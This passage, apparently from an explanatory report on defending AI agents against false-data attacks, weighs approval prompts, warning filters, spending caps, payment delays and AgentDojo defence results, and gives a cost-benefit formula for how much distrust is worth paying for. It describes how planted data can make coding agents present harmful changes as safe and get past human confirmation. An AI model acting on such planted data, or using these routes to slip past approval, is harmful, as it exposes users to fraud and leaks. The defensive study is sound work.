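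Asking the user to approve a payment may not stop an attack. Choi and colleagues describe coding agents that asked for approval before accepting a change to a program, but the explanation they displayed was based on the false data, so the harmful change looked safe. The operators at Natanz were misled in the same way by screens that showed recorded readings. A developer who inspected the change outside the agent could have detected the attack.

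Warnings can also mislead the user about what is wrong. The filter that checked planned actions referred 14 of the 108 false-data attacks to a person, but only one of those referrals gave the false data as the reason.

Confirmation is therefore more useful when the facts on the screen come from a source the adversary cannot reach. For example, the bank's app could show the payee's registered name and the actual balance, and let the user approve the payment there. Even then, users may decide badly. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests rules that require approval for certain actions, but it simulates the human approval, so its results do not measure whether people notice a false request.

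Like the gas tank's relief valve, a limit on the agent's actions works even if nobody notices the false data. If the bank allows the agent to spend at most 1,000 dollars a day, and the user compares the payments with the original bills once a week, an adversary can take at most 7,000 dollars between comparisons. This is true even if the agent believes every false result, as long as the bank enforces the limit and the agent cannot raise it.

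If the bank holds a payment until the next day, the user has time to cancel it, but only if they check. Delays do not help with actions such as sending a confidential file, which nobody can undo once the recipient has read it. The written limits tested in the AgentDojo comparison are similar to these measures, and they still let through 22.2 percent of the attacks. That figure counts successful attacks, so it would not reflect the benefit of a spending cap, which reduces the loss from each one.

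### How much distrust is worth paying for

An agent that distrusts everything may be too slow or too restricted to be worth using, and the AgentDojo results give this objection considerable force. Strict mode prevented every false-data attack, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by 50 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. If attacks are rare, a defence pays for itself when

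p × H × (reduction in attack success) > reduction in tasks completed

where p is the share of tasks that an adversary attacks and H is the harm from one successful attack, measured in completed tasks. Suppose an adversary attacks one task in a thousand. On the figures from the table, random tags are worth using if a successful attack does more harm than about 160 completed tasks do good. For written limits on actions the figure is about 190, and for strict mode about 1,000. An agent that already has the written limits should add strict mode's further protection only if the harm exceeds about 2,000 tasks.

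These thresholds are rough. The agent completed only about three fewer tasks out of 96 with the random tags, which could be chance. Every defence also faced the same attacks. Adapted attacks would probably succeed more often against the lighter defences, which would strengthen the case for strict mode.

The calculation also changes from task to task, because an adversary will concentrate on the tasks where it has the most to gain. Payments have a higher p and a higher H than newsletter summaries, so an agent could read and summarize freely but require a saved payee, a balance from an independent source and a spending cap before it pays anyone. The labels would have to stay with the data as it moves between tasks. Otherwise an adversary could plant a false account number in a newsletter, and the agent could save it in its notes and use it for a payment a week later.
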